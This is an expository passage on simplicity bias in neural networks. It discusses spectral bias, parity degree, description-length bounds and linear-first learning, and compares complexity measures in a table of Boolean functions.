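The term "spectral bias" comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019). Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to fit a sum of ten sine waves in one real variable between 0 and 1, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. Each gradient step used all 200 evenly spaced training points.

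The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, and so 100 times the energy. Two hundred points are more than enough to determine ten waves of these frequencies, so a lack of data can't explain the delay, though it can partly explain the one in the ten-bit parity experiment.

In a second test, Rahaman and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a trained network. This degraded the high-frequency parts of its output much more than the low-frequency parts, which suggests that high frequencies need finely tuned weights. The result fits their theory, in which the Fourier transform of a ReLU network shrinks as frequency rises, and its overall size depends on the size of the weights, which grow only gradually during training.

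Nobody can compute the full spectrum of an image classifier, because the input has too many dimensions. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) instead added waves of known frequency to the training labels of small photographs and recorded when each network began to fit them. The networks fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted high-frequency waves sooner, and weight decay delayed them.

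Larger training sets also made the learned functions smoother, but in the ten-bit experiment more data increased the energy at high degrees. The targets may explain the difference, since the ten-bit target contained high-degree terms that a small sample could not determine, while photograph labels may need few high frequencies.

### From frequency to degree

A parity is also a wave, which is why a single cosine unit can compute one. With each bit b equal to 0 or 1, the parity of the bits in S is

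$$\chi_S=\cos\Big(\pi\sum_{i\in S}b_i\Big).$$

The angle inside the cosine grows by π for each unit step along any of the k axes in S. It therefore changes by at most $\pi\sqrt k$ per unit of distance, which is a frequency of $\sqrt k/2$ cycles per unit. The full parity of 30 bits has about 5.5 times the frequency of a single bit. If networks learn low frequencies first, they should learn low-degree parities first.

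This argument is suggestive but is not a proof, because the data constrain the network only at the corners of the cube. Many continuous functions agree with the wave there. The polynomial $\prod_{i\in S}(1-2b_i)$ is one, and it doesn't oscillate between the corners. Slower waves can also do the job. For any small ε, the function

$$1-2\,\frac{\sin(\varepsilon b)}{\sin\varepsilon}$$

equals 1 at b = 0 and −1 at b = 1, so a product of k such factors computes the parity from slow waves alone. The price is large coefficients. With ε = 0.1, each factor contains a coefficient of about 20, and the product for ten bits contains one of about 10 trillion.

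Frequency can also be a poor guide to how much more slowly a network learns each higher degree. In the earlier example of a wide network of cosine units with random phases, where only the last layer learns, the input weights are the units' frequencies. With inputs of ±1 and Gaussian weights of variance 1/10, each extra bit in a parity makes weights at exactly the right frequency about 230,000 times rarer. But each extra bit slows learning only about tenfold, because lower-frequency waves also correlate with the parity on ±1 inputs.

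A theorem of Yang and Salman links low-degree bias on the Boolean cube more firmly to the same bias on continuous inputs. For a fixed k, when the number of input variables n is large, the k-th distinct kernel eigenvalue is nearly the same whether the inputs come from the Boolean cube, a sphere or a Gaussian distribution. The theorem does not cover the full parity, because k stays fixed as n grows. Yang and Salman describe degree as a natural but imperfect measure of complexity.

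### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experiments usually use Lempel–Ziv complexity instead.

Valle Pérez and colleagues based their sampling of random networks on a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f)\le2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its approximate description length, and a and b don't depend on f. The bound also applies to many other maps from random inputs to outputs, including the one from RNA sequences to their folded shapes.

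A preference for short descriptions has to be strong to matter, because about $2^K$ functions have description length K. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, every length receives the same total probability. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, functions with 110-bit descriptions are together about a million times as likely as those with 10-bit descriptions, so the network almost always computes a complicated function.

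In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the strength of the bias. They used networks with seven binary inputs, ten layers and tanh units, whose S-shaped activation resembles erf. Larger initial weights weaken the bias in these networks. With a weight scale of 1, random networks spread almost evenly over the complexity levels. With a scale of 8, most computed complicated functions, even though the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

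The networks then trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they classified all 64 correctly. On simple targets, the networks with large weights made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than the other kind of network did. On very complicated targets, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

The experiment shows that the strength of the bias matters, but it does not establish that description length is the right measure of it. Large weights also flatten the spectrum over degrees, as Yang and Salman found for erf networks, so raising the weight scale weakens both the preference for low degree and the preference for short descriptions.

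### Two functions that compress equally well

A smaller experiment separates degree from Lempel–Ziv complexity. In an appendix to the earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the networks learned functions of five bits from 16 of the 32 inputs. The output list was 0011 repeated eight times for one target and 1001 repeated eight times for another. Lempel–Ziv compression splits each list into four patterns, so the two functions have the same complexity. But the first is a single input bit, which has degree 1, and the second is the parity of two bits with its sign reversed, which has degree 2.

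The network with the standard weight scale learned the single bit but generalized less well on the two-bit parity, which also never appeared among 100 million random networks. Degree predicts this difference, but Lempel–Ziv complexity does not. Counting the operations in the shortest Boolean formula would also rank the single bit as simpler, so the result is stronger evidence against Lempel–Ziv complexity than against description length in general.

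On the full parity of five bits, the network did worse than guessing. Kernel theory explains how that can happen. Let L be the target's learnability, the average product of prediction and label over the cube. The product is 1 on the half of the cube that the network has fitted, so its average on the other half is 2L − 1, which is negative whenever L is below 1/2. For the exponential kernel with n = 5 and m = 16, the estimates are:

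| Target | L over the whole cube | Average product on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Two-bit parity | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Full parity | 0.02 | −0.97 |

The order matches the results, although the network was not this kernel. Since the learnabilities add up to m, a kernel that does better than guessing on some parities must do worse on others. Mingard and colleagues make the same point about parity using the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all learners perform equally well on average over all possible targets.

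The five-bit parity is a less clear test of compression than the two-bit parity. Its list of 32 outputs follows a very short rule: it begins 0110 1001, and each doubling of its length appends a copy with the zeros and ones swapped. But Lempel–Ziv compression detects only exact repeats, so it splits the list into about as many patterns as it would a list of 32 coin tosses.

Trained on 100 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs, the networks generalized well on both the two-bit parity and the full parity. From the same sample, the exponential kernel would learn a coefficient of only about 0.01 on the full parity. Gaussian initial weights therefore don't prevent a network from learning the full parity when n is small and the sample includes most of the possible inputs, but this result doesn't overturn the failures at 50 bits and above.

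### An upper limit on probability

The description-length account puts only an upper bound on a function's probability, so a function with a long description must be improbable, but a short description doesn't guarantee a high probability. Mingard and colleagues use the two-bit parity as an example of a function that is improbable despite its short description. The full parity's difficulty at 50 bits is therefore consistent with the account, even though the full parity has a short description at every length.

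Valle Pérez and colleagues also cite a lower bound under which the outputs of random draws usually lie close to the limit. This bound describes the functions that random networks typically compute, so some individual simple functions could still almost never appear.

Given this reply, the bound still holds but is less useful for prediction. The bound can explain why a network doesn't learn one of the many patternless functions that fit its data, but not why the network learns one function with a short description and misses another, such as a high-degree parity.

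### Linear functions first

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a network passes through a series of increasingly complex models. Until some point in training, a simpler model's output contains all the information about the label that the network's output does. The network later improves on that model without losing what it had learned. Paren summarizes the first stage as a linear model that the network retains to the end of training.

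For stages beyond the linear one, Nakkiran and colleagues compared an image classifier with shallower convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position. They used the number of layers as the measure of complexity. The information the classifier shared with each shallow network levelled off and stayed level even while the classifier overfitted. According to the paper, the correct measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the initial weights.

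On the Boolean cube, a linear function has degree at most 1, so linear-first learning looks like the first step of low-degree learning. But a linear classifier takes the sign of a linear function, and the sign can have high-degree terms, as majority does. A network that has learned only majority's degree-1 terms already classifies every input correctly, so both accounts predict the same accuracy even though its higher-degree coefficients are still wrong.

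A lone parity has no linear stage because it has no correlation with any single bit. Training a linear classifier on it with the usual logistic loss therefore leads to zero weights and an accuracy of 50%. Better linear classifiers can exist. For example, the opposite of the majority of three bits agrees with their parity on six of the eight inputs.

### Reliance on the easiest feature

Shah and colleagues study a more extreme preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Their artificial datasets contain several features that predict the label. In a linear feature, one threshold separates the two classes. In a five-slab feature, the classes alternate over five intervals. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone.

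Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the simplest feature. When Shah and colleagues randomized that feature in the test data, the networks ranked a positive example above a negative one only half the time, no better than random guessing. When they randomized all the complex features instead, the ranking stayed perfect. Adding more complex features didn't change this.

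A four-bit parity is the Boolean counterpart of a five-slab feature, because its value alternates over the five possible counts of −1s. If a single bit and a four-bit parity both predict every training label, a preference for fewer slabs and a preference for low degree both favour the single bit. The experiment therefore supports a low-degree bias as much as a preference for fewer slabs. The networks also ignored the complex features even at the end of training, so the result is not only about the order of learning.

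In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that studies of simplicity bias rely on partly artificial data because "feature" has no general definition. They instead define a simple feature as one that depends on a low-dimensional projection of the input. By that measure, the full parity is as simple as a single bit, because it depends only on the sum of the bits, which is a one-dimensional projection.

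### The same functions on every measure

Paren argues that all these measures reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, and that they probably correlate closely except on carefully constructed functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures correlated in their random networks, though they differed in which regularities they detected.

The table scores six functions of 30 bits. The majority covers 29 bits, to avoid ties. The staircase function equals $x_1$, with its sign reversed when $x_2=x_3=-1$, and expands to

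$$\tfrac12\big(x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_3-x_1x_2x_3\big).$$

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the function once its type is known. The slab count is the smallest number of alternating intervals needed to separate the classes along a weighted sum of the inputs. The table has no column for frequency because, for parities, frequency rises with degree.

| Function | Degree | Average sensitivity | Description length | Best linear classifier | Slabs | Leap |
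|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit | 1 | 1 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| Majority of 29 bits | 29 | 4.3 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| Staircase | 3 | 2 | 14 | 88% | 3 | 1 |
| Three-bit parity | 3 | 3 | 12 | 75% | 4 | 3 |
| Full parity | 30 | 30 | 0 | 57% | 31 | 30 |
| Coin-toss function | 30 | 15 | 1.07 billion | 50% | About 500 million | 1 |

Transformers learn majority perfectly on 100 bits, as every column except degree would suggest. The highest degree among its terms is a poor guide here, as it is for AND, because about 65% of majority's energy is at degree 1. Degree and sensitivity are still related in general, since Hao Huang proved in 2019 that every Boolean function has an input whose sensitivity is at least the square root of the function's degree. But that bound applies to the most sensitive input, and the average sensitivity can be far lower.

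By description length, the full parity is simpler than a three-bit parity, because its description doesn't have to specify which bits it uses. Degree, sensitivity, slabs and leap all predict the opposite order, which matches the results of training. Ordinary networks learned three-bit parities among 30 bits within 100,000 steps, while networks with Gaussian weights failed to learn full parities of 50 bits.

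The staircase and the three-bit parity have the same degree and almost the same description length. Leap separates them most clearly. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network needs on the order of n steps to learn the staircase and n² to learn the parity. This comparison supports leap as a measure of simplicity only for networks whose features change during training.

Description length is a better guide than average sensitivity to whether a parity or a coin-toss function is harder to learn. Average sensitivity ranks the full parity as harder, but networks learned the full parity of seven bits from 100 examples, while no learner can predict the unseen outputs of a coin-toss function. Paren's results on parities of half the bits, which are as sensitive as a typical coin-toss function, also support description length.

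The coin-toss function also shows a limit of leap, which gives no useful prediction when the target depends on all the bits in an arbitrary way. Nearly all the function's coefficients are nonzero, including those on the single bits, so its leap is 1.

### Where the architecture changes the ranking

A measure defined only by the target gives the same score for every network, but how easy a target is to learn depends on the network. LSTMs, for example, learn the full parity more easily than a four-bit parity hidden in a longer input, while degree and average sensitivity both predict the opposite. The full parity has a short description, and an LSTM's running memory makes it easy to compute.

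The activation function also affects how strongly a network prefers simple functions. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for compressible functions in tanh networks by enlarging the weights, but the same change barely affected ReLU networks. Paren cites a 2024 paper by Teney and colleagues that traces simplicity bias to architectural components such as activation functions, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization. If they are right, a ranking measured on ReLU networks may not hold for networks with other components.
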